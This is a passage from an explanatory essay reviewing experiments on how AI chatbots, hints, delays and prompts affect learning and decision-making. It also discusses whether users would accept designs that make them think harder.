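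Withholding answers does not reliably help either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 199 American college students got either the right answer and an explanation at once, or encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer at once did better on the later test, and those who got hints reported more mental effort. One would expect the opposite from the Turkish school experiment. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor used guidance written by teachers and never gave the answer away, whereas the American hints came from AI and eventually led to the answer. The students given hints may have done worse because poor hints only delayed a good explanation.

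Making students wait has had mixed results too:

- Among 97 graduate students learning to find faults in programs, those who got AI help only after making their own attempt did better work during the exercise, but their scores on the later test did not differ reliably from the others'.
- German university students who had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot learned less than those who could use it at once.
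- In Spain, students did better on a reading test when software decided when they could use a chatbot than when they could use it freely, but not reliably better than students with no chatbot.

Larger trials have had mixed results. In one, nearly 7,000 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor carefully designed to give hints and explanations. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their overall learning. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils took part in an eight-week trial of a Google tutoring tool, and those who used it gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in mathematics. But they worked in pairs, on goals set by their teachers, so the software may not account for all of the gain.

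### Whether people would choose the remedy

An effective remedy will do little good if people avoid it. In an English study that Walker and colleagues describe, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In another study, a chatbot that taught by asking questions engaged students more, but they found it less helpful than one that answered directly. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted their AI more did worse when it was wrong.

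These preferences are a problem for the third position, because companies want people to enjoy using their chatbots. A company that judged its designs by user ratings might drop the version that taught people more.

But people don't always dislike being made to think. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had each worked with no prompt, the assumptions prompt and the what-if prompt. Six liked the assumptions prompt best, four liked the what-if prompt best, and only one preferred no prompt, complaining that the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". The interviewees were paid by the hour and had no deadline of their own, so people at work might be less patient.

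Interrupting people only when a mistake would be expensive could ease the conflict. A chatbot could tell the woman at once which documents to take to the council offices, but ask for her current heating bill and her own guess at the savings before recommending a heat pump. Answering would take her a few minutes, and the decision involves thousands of pounds. None of these experiments varied the interruption with the stakes, so nobody knows whether people would accept this approach or make better decisions with it.

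Feedback is another promising remedy. It helped Jones and colleagues' students resist a bad chatbot, and it helped Shaw and Nave's participants when combined with rewards. But only someone who knows the right answer can give feedback. The woman with the boiler will not find out whether the £600 saving was real until she has bought the heat pump and paid a year's bills.
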